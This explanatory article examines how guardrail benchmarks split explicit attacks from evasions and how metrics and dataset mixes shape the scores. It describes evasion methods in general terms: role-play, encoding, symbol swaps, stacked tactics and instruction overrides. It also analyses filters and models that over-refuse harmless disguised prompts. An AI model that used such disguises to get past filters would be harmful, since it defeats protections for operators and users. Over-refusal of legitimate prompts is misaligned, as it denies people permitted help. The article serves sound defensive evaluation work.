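# Difficulty tiers in guardrail benchmarks: do results on explicit attacks predict results on evasions?

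## Input filters, explicit attacks and evasions

An input filter, also sold as a guardrail or detector, is a classifier that checks text before it reaches a language model and blocks what it classifies as harmful or hostile. Companies that build products on language models use these filters because models trained to refuse bad requests sometimes comply with them. Researchers test filters on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of attacks mixed with harmless prompts. Many benchmarks sort the attacks into two tiers. The easy tier holds explicit attacks, in which the attacker states the purpose openly. The hard tier holds evasions, which the attacker has reworded, disguised or optimised so that a filter fails to recognise them. Good filters now catch nearly everything in some easy tiers, but those results may not predict how well they catch evasions.

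An input filter sits between the user and the model. It scores each prompt, and the application then passes the prompt on or blocks it. Blocking a prompt at this stage also saves the cost of running the main model (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*). Some products add a second filter on the output to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. If the model is an agent that reads web pages and email, the input filter can scan those too. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning agent whose filter drops a review page containing malicious instructions before the agent processes it.

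The smallest filters in common use are text classifiers with tens of millions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), which developers fine-tune on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters. The smaller one takes about 19 milliseconds per prompt on a data-centre chip and returns only a label, "benign" or "malicious". *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 defences, including a cruder classifier that checks only which words occur in the prompt.

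A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned or prompted to judge text. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0, for example, is an 8-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned to answer "yes" or "no". Some guard models take a written policy with each prompt, so the operator can change what counts as unsafe without retraining the model. An operator can also prompt a general language model to judge text without fine-tuning it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 specialised and general systems. The best systems of each kind caught 93–96% of plainly worded harmful content, and the specialised ones ran about five times faster.

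Operators can also chain filters. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) recommends small classifiers for a first pass and larger models for the difficult cases. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) instead describes a filter that reads the protected model's internal activations after the model receives a prompt and before it answers. All of these filters can themselves be attacked, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that filters may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

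### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that it should refuse. A prompt injection is text meant to replace the instructions a developer or user has given the model. The attacker may type it directly or plant it in a document, an email or a tool's output. When the text is planted, the user is often the victim.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, make the clearest distinction, defining a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how the attack works. Getting a translation tool to write code is an injection, even though it breaks only the application's own rules. Using a sob story to get forbidden content from a model with no developer instructions is a jailbreak, even though there are no such instructions to override. Many attacks are both. Usage is not settled, though. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software-security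 foundation OWASP, calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection", while Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about the subject, had already complained that people used one term when they meant the other.

The confusion matters because a filter can be good at detecting injections and poor at detecting harmful requests, or the reverse. An injection that tells a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor contains nothing harmful, so a filter trained to spot harmful topics has nothing to detect. A filter that looks for override instructions may let through a direct request for help with a crime, because the request doesn't contain one.

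Some datasets mix jailbreaks with prompt injections. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) fits its injection detectors on a pool that includes AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections built around harmful requests. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 datasets, about 105,000 samples in total, that cover jailbreaks, planted injections, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation defines the two attacks separately but labels both "malicious"; the previous version had a label for injections. By contrast, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a different dataset for each attack, and Damianakis and Psounis left pure jailbreak collections out of their corpus of 444,498 attack instructions because those prompts have no trusted instruction to override. A vendor's claim that a filter "resists prompt injection" is therefore hard to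 interpret without knowing what was in the test. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which sorts injections along nine dimensions, also criticizes blanket claims of resistance.

### One request, openly and in disguise

The purpose of an explicit attack is clear from its wording. A mild example is "Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work on Friday," which a filter only has to recognise as a request for a forged document. An explicit injection is an equally plain command to the model to drop its earlier instructions and do something else.

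An attacker who expects a filter can keep the request and change its appearance. In the role-play version, the prompt gives the model a character in an invented scene, and writing the note becomes part of the character's job. In the encoded version, the attacker encodes the sentence as a string that the model can decode but that contains none of the telltale words. A cruder method swaps some letters for symbols, so that the model can still make out the request while the filter receives unfamiliar fragments.

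NIST lists all of these methods and gives two explanations for why they work on language models. Role-play makes a model's tendency to follow instructions conflict with its safety training. Encoding and altered characters produce text that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover. The second explanation fits filters too, perhaps better, because a filter is often much smaller than the model behind it, so there may be more text that only the model can understand.

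An evasion counts as one even if it fails against the model. Waibl and colleagues hold that a filter should block anything that could be dangerous and need not distinguish jailbreaks that work from those that don't. Recall, the share of attacks that the filter flags, therefore differs from attack success rate, the share that achieve their goal against the whole system. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter called Jev, the model with no filter answered 349 of AdvBench's 520 openly harmful requests, so about a third of those attacks would have failed anyway.

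The boundary between the tiers also shifts, because an evasion that enough people copy becomes easy to recognise. Chennabasappa and colleagues count prompts that assign the model a villainous role among the *explicit* techniques that Prompt Guard 2 targets, because such prompts are repetitive and have recognisable patterns. A filter trained on thousands of these prompts will easily detect another, but one trained only on plain harmful requests may well miss it.

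### How the scores work

Most filters give each input a score, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. Here is an invented filter on 100 attacks and 900 harmless inputs, at two thresholds:

| | Lower threshold: flagged | Lower threshold: let through | Higher threshold: flagged | Higher threshold: let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
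| 900 harmless inputs | 45 | 855 | 9 | 891 |

At the lower threshold, recall is 80/100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags, is 45/900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks: the filter flagged 80 + 45 = 125 inputs, so precision is 80/125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

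At the higher threshold, the filter flags 9 of 900 harmless inputs, an FPR of exactly 1%. Its *recall at 1% FPR* is therefore its recall at this threshold, 60%. Precision rises to 60/69, or 87%. F1 stays at about 0.71, even though the filter now misses twice as many attacks and flags a fifth as many harmless inputs. For this reason, Artificial Analysis, which ranks filters by average F1, also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed.

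Fixing the FPR allows filters to be compared at a false-alarm rate that might be acceptable in a real product. It can also reveal differences that don't show up in other measures, such as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input. On Meta's private English test set, Chennabasappa and colleagues report an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.98 for the larger version of its successor, which makes the old filter slightly better by that measure. But at 1% FPR, the old filter caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one caught 97.5%.

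A filter can also rank attacks above harmless inputs quite well and still miss most attacks at the threshold it uses. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a small model, Tev1-0.8B, which had an AUC of 0.933 but flagged only 12 of 125 attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Some systems reduce the problem by using two thresholds. One set-up in the Jev study blocks the highest-scoring prompts, passes those with middling scores to the model, and then checks the model's answers.

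Another weakness of precision and F1 is that they depend on how common attacks are in the test. Zizzo and colleagues ran Granite Guardian on two sets, one with about 16% attacks and the other with 3.5%. Recall was similar, at 91.6% and 94.4%, but precision fell from 90.5% to 39.8%. Part of the drop reflects worse performance, since the FPR implied by their figures rose from about 2% to about 5%. If the FPR had not changed, precision would still have fallen to roughly 65%, only because attacks were rarer.

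An FPR of 1% also means different things on different sets of harmless inputs. Benchmarks often include hard-benign prompts, which are harmless but look like attacks. For instance, XSTest has 250 safe prompts containing words that usually appear in unsafe requests. Jev blocked 24 of them (9.6%).

### Why benchmarks separate the tiers

The two tiers represent different kinds of users. Explicit attacks come from people who type a harmful request on a whim or paste in a well-known override. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe such techniques as a common entry point for novices and automated tools. A determined attacker will keep rephrasing the request, and NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find. An operator can reasonably give more weight to results on explicit attacks if it worries mainly about casual misuse, but not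 if it is guarding something that a skilled attacker wants.

Easy tiers also become less useful once the leading filters score about the same on them, and a benchmark then needs harder material to tell those filters apart. With its input gate on, Jev blocked 517 of the 520 AdvBench requests. A rival that blocked 519 would be ahead by two prompts, too small a difference to decide between products. Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference between the top specialised filters and the top general models on plain harmful content.

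A single pooled figure doesn't show which attacks get through. Suppose that 80 of the 100 attacks in the table were explicit and 20 were evasions. The filter that flagged 80 might have caught all the explicit attacks and none of the evasions, or it might have caught 64 explicit attacks and 16 evasions. Its recall is 80% in both cases, but in the first case an attacker could get past it by disguising the request. Real filters are also uneven. Zizzo and colleagues found that detection varied significantly with the style of jailbreak.

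Separate tiers take more work to build, however, and hard ones become outdated as attackers change their methods. Much of that work would be unnecessary if scores on explicit attacks predicted scores on evasions. An operator deciding whether a filter is good enough needs to predict the *level*, or roughly what share of evasions the filter will catch if it catches 97% of explicit attacks. A buyer choosing among several filters may need to predict only the *ranking*, or whether the filter that leads on explicit attacks will still lead on evasions.

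Whether a filter's easy-tier score predicts its hard-tier score is a separate question from whether the ranking of filters carries over between tiers. Suppose three filters score 99%, 97% and 95% on the easy tier. If they score 85%, 50% and 20% on the hard tier, the ranking carries over, but the easy-tier scores gave no warning of how far each would drop. If they instead score 60%, 62% and 61%, anyone who knew that filters of this sort land near 60% could forecast the hard-tier scores to within a point or two, but the easy-tier ranking would not help in choosing the best filter. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) asks the ranking question about injection detectors, testing whether a detector's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another.

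## How benchmarks construct an easy tier and a hard tier

Benchmark builders create a hard tier in several ways. Some collect explicit attacks and evasions separately. Others take explicit attacks and disguise them, using one or more techniques. A builder can also run a filter over a large pool of attacks and keep the ones the filter misses. If a filter catches 95% of the easy tier and 60% of the hard tier, the gap may come entirely from the disguises, or partly from hard-tier prompts that cover other subjects or no longer ask for anything harmful. How likely these other differences are depends on how the builder made the hard tier.

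Collecting the easy and hard tiers separately takes the least work. A benchmark builder might take plain requests from one collection and jailbreaks posted online from another. PIDS-Bench, a benchmark for injection detectors, keeps separate stress sets. But two separate collections differ in many ways besides disguise.

### WildGuardTest

The test set WildGuardTest labels its prompts "vanilla" or "adversarial". To build it, Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) listed narrow topics under 13 kinds of harm and had GPT-4 write plain harmful requests about them. GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a request for Captain Ahab's social security number.

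For the hard tier, the researchers rewrote plain prompts like these, both harmful and harmless. They searched two large sets of real chatbot conversations for queries that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, then had GPT-4 separate the goal of each query from the tactics in it. They then drew two to seven tactics at random from the resulting pool and worked them into a plain prompt.

The test set originally had 1,725 prompts, each paired with a model's response. Three people labelled each pair, and the majority label became final. They agreed moderately on whether prompts were harmful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Artificial Analysis still uses 1,699 of the prompts as one of the three test sets over which it averages F1.

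Rao and colleagues reported F1 separately for each tier. The filters are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest:

| Filter | F1, plain prompts | F1, disguised prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 with a classification prompt | 93.4 | 81.6 | 11.8 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 82.0 | 74.5 | 7.5 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 77.9 | 62.9 | 15.0 |
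| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama Guard | 70.5 | 32.6 | 37.9 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 16.3 | 6.8 | 9.5 |

Every filter did worse on disguised prompts, but the size of the drop varied greatly. WildGuard, the researchers' own guard model, had the smallest drop, and it had been trained on prompts from the same process that produced the disguised ones.

Some of each drop could be an artefact of F1, which rises with the share of attacks in a set. The training data from this process has 16,513 harmful and 6,017 harmless plain prompts (73% harmful), compared with 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless disguised prompts (50% harmful). If the test set has the same proportions, a hypothetical filter with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on both tiers would have an F1 of about 87 on plain prompts and 84 on disguised ones. That three-point gap is about half of WildGuard's drop but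 a small part of Llama Guard 2's.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, makes the comparison between plain and disguised requests more directly. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe a paired protocol:

1. The testers send a plain hazardous request, called a seed prompt, to the system.
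2. An automated judge marks the response as "violating" or "non-violating" under a written safety standard.
3. The testers disguise the same seed with a known jailbreak technique and send it to the same system.
4. The same judge marks the new response, with the original seed as context.

In version 0.5 they applied every technique to every seed. The main result is the Resilience Gap, where NVR is the non-violating rate, or the share of responses that the judge marks as non-violating:

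Resilience Gap = NVR (baseline) − NVR (under attack)

Goel and colleagues tested 39 text systems with 1,200 seeds. Every system scored lower under attack, and the average non-violating rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a Resilience Gap of 19.8 percentage points.

The October 2026 release keeps the protocol and the formula. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used 264 seeds, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard, and reported results for 11 attacks on eight open-weight models. The non-violating rate fell from 88.9% on plain requests to 81.4% on disguised ones, a gap of 7.6 points. They warn against treating the smaller gap as a sign of progress, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models had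 negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones.

The Resilience Gap describes a whole system, with or without an input filter. If a filter misses a disguised request but the model behind it refuses, the response still counts as non-violating. Testers can run the benchmark on a model with filters attached, which Maple and colleagues expect to do better, but the result would not show how much the filters contributed. The equivalent for a filter alone would be its recall on the plain seeds minus its recall on the disguised versions.

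MLCommons also uses the word "tier", but it sorts jailbreaks by whether benchmark reports should cover them rather than by difficulty. The tiers come from version 0.7, which MLCommons (2026) describes as a methodology and not a benchmark release. For that version, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) classifies jailbreaks by how they manipulate the prompt. It assigns the mechanisms that benchmark reports should cover to Tier 1, and those for wider research to Tiers 2 and 3. Version 1.0 draws its reportable attacks from Tier 1, and some categories of these attacks led to unsafe responses about three times as often as others. The easy tier in this design is the set of undisguised seeds, which have no tier number.

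MLCommons also has an unusual division between plain and disguised prompts. It counts direct override commands as attacks to apply to a seed prompt, whereas a benchmark for injection detectors might well put them in its easy tier. Two filters' scores on "explicit attacks" may therefore be based on different kinds of prompts.

### What pairing controls for

The version 1.0 results show that two tiers can differ widely without any disguise. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe responses 1.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for plain requests for sexual content. A benchmark with the first kind in its easy tier and the second in its hard tier would show a difference of almost 19 points, more than twice the average effect of the jailbreaks. Pairing removes this problem because both versions of a prompt have the same subject and origin. Length may still differ, since a role-play scene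 takes more words than a bare request, but that difference is part of the disguise.

WildGuardTest controls for less. Its disguised prompts began as plain prompts of the same sort, so the tiers should be similar in subject and source. But Rao and colleagues report one score for each tier and do not compare individual disguised prompts with their originals.

Pairs also show how many individual results changed. Take *n* pairs, and let *a* be the number in which the plain version got a safe response and the disguised version an unsafe one. Let *b* be the number in which the reverse happened. All other pairs cancel out, so:

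Resilience Gap = (*a* − *b*) / *n*

A gap of 20 points over 100 pairs could mean that 20 responses became unsafe and none became safe, or that 35 became unsafe and 15 became safe. Goel and colleagues suggest that many changes in both directions indicate that a system's ordinary safety and its resistance to jailbreaks are fairly independent. For a filter, such changes would mean that the score on an explicit request is a poor predictor of the score on the same request in disguise.

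Pairing a plain prompt with a disguised version does not control for how familiar a system is with each. MLCommons takes its seeds from a public practice set but keeps the disguised versions secret, so a developer could have trained a system on the plain versions without seeing the disguised ones.

The baseline in version 1.0 is also small. With 24 seeds and eight models, the 1.6% figure for violent crime represents three unsafe responses out of 192. To choose the seeds, the researchers screened about 12,000 practice prompts on 12 systems, dropped any that drew fewer than two unsafe responses, and favoured those that most systems had handled safely. Two reviewers then picked short, direct requests that would be simple to disguise. This non-random selection makes sense for testing whether jailbreaks break down existing safeguards, but it also favours prompts with plenty of room for the score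 to fall.

### Several techniques at once

Real attackers combine techniques, so Rao and colleagues use two to seven tactics in each prompt. BELLS sorts its prompts on two axes, the harm in the request and how the request is disguised. BELLS-O includes prompts that combine techniques.

Whether adding techniques makes a prompt harder to detect depends on how the filter works. Extra techniques can obscure the request from a filter that classifies its meaning, but they give a filter that looks for signs of a jailbreak more chances to find one. Suppose a filter recognises any given technique 20% of the time, independently of the others. It would flag 36% of prompts with two techniques (1 − 0.8²) and 79% of prompts with seven (1 − 0.8⁷). Real techniques are not independent, but a benchmark that equates the number of techniques with difficulty needs evidence that recall falls as the number rises.

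Stacking also makes a miss hard to explain. If a filter lets through a prompt that combines a fictional scene, odd formatting and a claim of authority, the result does not show which was responsible. MLCommons assigns each attack to a single category according to its main mechanism, so its results are more informative about individual techniques. In version 1.0, role-play and templates led to unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding, direct overrides and small changes to the wording were between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the 11.1% for plain requests.

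Because techniques differ this much, a benchmark builder could make the hard tier look much harder or much easier by changing which techniques it includes. Goel and colleagues found that two of their tactics had a large effect and one had almost none. Their benchmark weighted all tactics equally, so the weak ones lowered the average.

### Attacks that a filter missed

The most direct way to get difficult attacks is to keep the ones that beat an existing filter. This saves work and guarantees that the hard tier isn't already solved by that filter, but it makes comparisons between filters unfair.

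Suppose filters A and B each catch 800 of the same 1,000 attacks, and a benchmark builder makes a hard tier from the 200 that A missed. A's recall on this tier is 0% by construction. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B catches about 160 of the 200, or 80%. If half of B's 200 misses are in the tier, it catches 100, or 50%. In either case B looks far better than A, even though the two are equally good on the full pool, because the tier measures how much a filter's mistakes overlap with A's. A tier built from B's misses would reverse the result.

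A filter that shares A's training data or underlying model will tend to miss the same attacks, so it will also do badly. A filter of a completely different design gets an advantage that it may not have on new attacks. Selecting attacks with several filters spreads the bias across them, but a cleaner solution is to leave every filter used in the selection out of the ranking.

MLCommons has a similar rule: a model that helped to create or tune the attacks is ineligible for testing. In version 1.0, the researchers tried different settings of each attack on three models and kept the settings that succeeded most often. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight systems tested, despite the rule, and a version of it had generated the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's gap may be too large as a result.

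Maple and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the error from the attack that Qwen helped to generate. Let *R* be the model's unsafe-response rate over all 11 attacks. Even if that attack succeeded every time, the rate over the other ten would be (11*R* − 1)/10, which is lower than *R* by (1 − *R*)/10. If *R* is 40%, the difference is six points. They say that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. But the limit does not cover the effect of tuning the other attacks on Qwen.

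Filters can influence a benchmark in less obvious ways. Rao and colleagues mined their tactics from conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, so a tactic that always got past that filter could not enter the pool. This should have favoured OpenAI's filter, but it still came last on the finished prompts. Later, they ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected the items where it disagreed with the human label. Any label they corrected would have moved towards GPT-4's answer, which may give GPT-4 an advantage in the table above.

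### Disguises that remove the harm

Disguising a request can change what it asks for. The request for a forged doctor's note, for example, might become a prompt that asks for a scene in which a character hands a note to a manager, but doesn't ask for the note's text. A model could answer that without helping anyone forge anything. If the benchmark keeps the label "harmful" because the original request was harmful, it records a miss when a filter correctly lets the new prompt through.

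In a whole-system test, diluted prompts have the opposite effect. The model writes a harmless scene, the judge marks the response as non-violating, and the system appears to have resisted an attack. Diluted prompts therefore exaggerate the drop in a filter's recall but shrink the Resilience Gap, so the same badly made hard tier could produce both a large drop and a small gap.

A disguise can also make a request unreadable to the model. Maple and colleagues point to earlier research on a capability threshold. Below it, a model gives a harmless answer only because it cannot decode an encoded request, while a more capable model may decode the request and comply. They think this may explain the low success rate of encoding in their results. The correct label for an encoded request can therefore depend on which model the filter protects. Waibl and colleagues, who want filters to block anything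 that could be dangerous, would presumably count the request as an attack regardless of the model, but an operator with a small model might reasonably see the block as unnecessary.

The best check is to have people label the finished prompt rather than the original. Rao and colleagues did this, but their kappa was 0.55, so many of the labels may be doubtful. MLCommons discards invalid or incomplete transformations and replaces them with prompts from another attack in the same category. Outsiders cannot check the result, because MLCommons withholds the attack prompts to prevent developers from training on them and attackers from copying them. It keeps the evidence for authorised auditors.

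Judging the response instead of the prompt introduces other errors. On 859 responses with human labels, the version 1.0 judge passed 16.4% of the violating responses as safe and marked 37.9% of the safe ones as violating. Its false-alarm rate must have been much lower on the benchmark's own responses, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals. It marked only 11.1% of them as unsafe at baseline and 18.7% under attack, whereas a 37.9% false-alarm rate would have produced at least 37.9% even if every response were harmless. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the Resilience Gap or to estimate how much of a 7.6-point difference is due to the judge.

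### Disguised prompts that are harmless

People also write role-play scenes, paste encoded text and make typing mistakes for innocent reasons. If every strange-looking prompt in a benchmark is an attack, a filter can do well by flagging anything strange.

Suppose a test has 100 evasions and 100 ordinary harmless prompts. One filter flags prompts only for looking strange. It catches 95 of the evasions and wrongly flags one harmless prompt, for an F1 of 0.97. Another flags prompts based on the user's apparent intent. It catches 80 evasions and wrongly flags two harmless prompts, for an F1 of 0.88. Now add 100 harmless prompts in the same disguises as the attacks. The first filter flags 95 of these, and its F1 falls to 0.65. The second flags two and its F1 slips to 0.87, so the better filter scores higher only when the test includes disguised harmless prompts.

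Rao and colleagues found a milder version of this when they put filters around a chat model called Tulu 2, checking both its prompts and its responses. They used 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all disguised. With no filter, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded and the model refused none of the harmless prompts:

| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
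| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

The defensive version of Aegis-Guard is a clear second on the attacks alone. But the system refused 40 of the 250 harmless prompts when using it, compared with two when using Llama Guard 2.

Precision would hide the problem, because this set has eight attacks for every harmless prompt. A filter that caught 1,750 attacks and wrongly flagged 40 harmless prompts would still have a precision of about 98%. A benchmark should therefore report the false-positive rate on disguised harmless prompts separately.

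MLCommons has no harmless seeds, so a system that refuses every prompt that looks like a jailbreak would get an excellent score. Maple and colleagues note that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe" and recommend looking at capability scores as well. They suggest that such refusals could explain the three negative gaps, as could prompts that the models failed to understand and errors by the judge. They cannot yet tell these explanations apart, but say that future work may test separately for refusals caused by the style of a jailbreak and refusals caused by the request inside it.

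## How the mix of tiers sets the headline score

A benchmark with two tiers usually still publishes a headline score, a single figure for each filter that combines them. If the figure is recall, it is a weighted average:

pooled recall = Σ (tier's share of the attacks × recall on that tier)

The recalls depend on the filter, but the shares depend on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark builder included. Changing the shares can change which filter comes first. Suppose filter A catches 98% of explicit attacks and 40% of evasions, while filter B catches 90% and 65%:

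| Evasions as a share of attacks | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 65.0% |

The order flips at the point where A's lead on the easy tier offsets B's lead on the hard tier:

hard share at the flip = (98 − 90) / [(98 − 90) + (65 − 40)] = 8/33 ≈ 24%

A is the better choice for an operator who expects fewer than 24% of attacks to be evasions, and B is better for one who expects more.

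A filter that beats its rivals on both tiers will also have the highest overall score at any mix, provided that all of them are tested on the same mix. But vendors often test on different benchmarks. Suppose filter C catches 95% of explicit attacks and 60% of evasions, and filter D catches 90% and 50%. If C's vendor uses a test that is half evasions, C scores 77.5%. If D's vendor uses a test with 10% evasions, D scores 86%, even though it is worse on both tiers.

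### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks posted online and ordinary conversation. Young wrote the other 145, many of which present a request as academic research or corporate security testing. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

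Those three figures are enough to recover the mix:

share of new prompts = (91.0 − 85.3) / (91.0 − 33.8) ≈ 10%

The counts agree, since 145 is 10% of 1,445. (The rows in Young's list of sources add up to 1,545, but the stated totals fit 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones.) With equal numbers of public and new prompts, Qwen3Guard would have scored about 62% and lost first place to Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, at about 66%. WildGuard would also have beaten it, at about 64%. Qwen3Guard falls behind both once new prompts make up roughly a third of the test.

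A filter can show only a small drop on new prompts because it already scored poorly on the old ones. Young recommends judging filters by how little they drop, and by that standard the best are Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which went from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Llama Guard 3 1B, which went from 60.9% to 51.0%. A coin toss would score 50% on both sets and show no drop. These two models also got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. Granite Guardian 3.2 sometimes answered a prompt instead of judging it, and a filter that fails for reasons unrelated to the attack will fail about equally often on both tiers.

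Another problem with the gaps is that they are differences in accuracy, which counts correct verdicts on harmless prompts as well as on attacks. Young's totals imply that the public set has 800 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 attacks and only 10 harmless prompts. A filter that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points, even though it caught no attacks in either.

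The published figures make it possible to work out recall to within a few points. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of all 935 attacks, or 204. It was right about 36 of the new prompts, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 new attacks. The remaining 168 to 178 must have been among the 800 public attacks. The same calculation for eight of the models gives:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public attacks | Recall, new attacks |
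|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
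| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard missed a much larger share of the attacks in the new set, with recall falling by 53 to 62 points. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets, and its accuracy fell by 26 points almost entirely because the new set has few harmless prompts.

Young's split between public and new prompts also only roughly matches the split between explicit attacks and evasions, because 700 of the 800 public attacks are jailbreaks and only 100 are plain requests. Averaged over all ten models, error rates were between 8.9% and 27.8% on the categories of plain request, about 55% on the public jailbreaks, and 96.8% on the new prompts with a corporate framing. The 91.0% score on the "easy" public prompts therefore combines results on plain requests and jailbreaks. Some of the new prompts' labels are also debatable. For example,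 one prompt labeled as an attack asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and a filter that lets it through is scored as missing an attack. A low score on the new prompts could mean that they are harder or only that they are less familiar.

### Averaging over datasets

Many comparisons combine several datasets, and the averaging method then determines the mix of tiers in the headline score. Pooling all the prompts weights them equally, so the largest dataset counts most. Averaging the datasets' scores instead makes a prompt in a small dataset count for more than one in a large dataset, because each dataset has the same weight.

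Artificial Analysis's June 2026 comparison, a partnership with NVIDIA that includes NVIDIA's own filters, averages the F1 scores on WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). ToxicChat consists of real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. Artificial Analysis weighted the three datasets equally to stop ToxicChat, which has 70% of the prompts, from dominating the score. As a result, each XSTest prompt has about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt.

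This average is a reasonable summary of how a filter handles varied material, including real traffic and harmless prompts that look dangerous. It reveals little about evasions. Of the three datasets, only WildGuardTest has a tier of deliberately disguised prompts, and Artificial Analysis does not report that tier separately. WildGuardTest has 754 harmful prompts, of which 341 are disguised. If recall were averaged in the same way as F1, the disguised attacks would have a weight of 1/3 × 341/754, or about 15%. A filter could lose 20 points of recall on them and drop only three points in the average. (Pooling all the attacks by item would raise their weight to about 26%, because ToxicChat contains so few attacks.)

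*RealGuard* (2026) weights each dataset's F1 by its number of samples. On five datasets of model responses, this gives Llama Guard 3 8B a score of 65.1 and Roblox Guard 81.4, a difference of 16 points. With equal weights, the scores would be 71.7 and 82.1, a difference of about 10 points. The difference shrinks mostly because one dataset on which Llama Guard does badly would count for less.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) rank 35 filters by the geometric mean of scores on 19 groups of tests. A very low score on any one group lowers this mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. The researchers' own filter comes third, but falls to fifth without the three internal groups that they wrote and used during development.

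### F1 on tiers with different shares of harmless inputs

Because F1 depends on how common attacks are, it can even rise from one tier to the next when a filter does worse. Oblakov and colleagues provide a clear example. They tested filters on Russian prompts, first clean and then with surface disguises such as transliteration and random capital letters. These are the results for Qwen3Guard-8B:

| | Clean prompts | Disguised prompts |
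|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 345 of 4,579 | 2,756 of 6,355 |
| Attacks missed | 8% | 15% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3% | 5% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The filter missed more attacks and flagged more harmless prompts on the disguised tier than on the clean one, but its F1 rose by nine points. Only 7.5% of the clean prompts are harmful, so even a 3% false-positive rate produces about two false alarms for every five attacks caught. In the disguised tier, 43% of prompts are harmful, so a 5% rate produces fewer than one false alarm for every ten attacks caught. If the disguised tier had the same share of harmful prompts as the clean one, F1 would have fallen to about 0.69.

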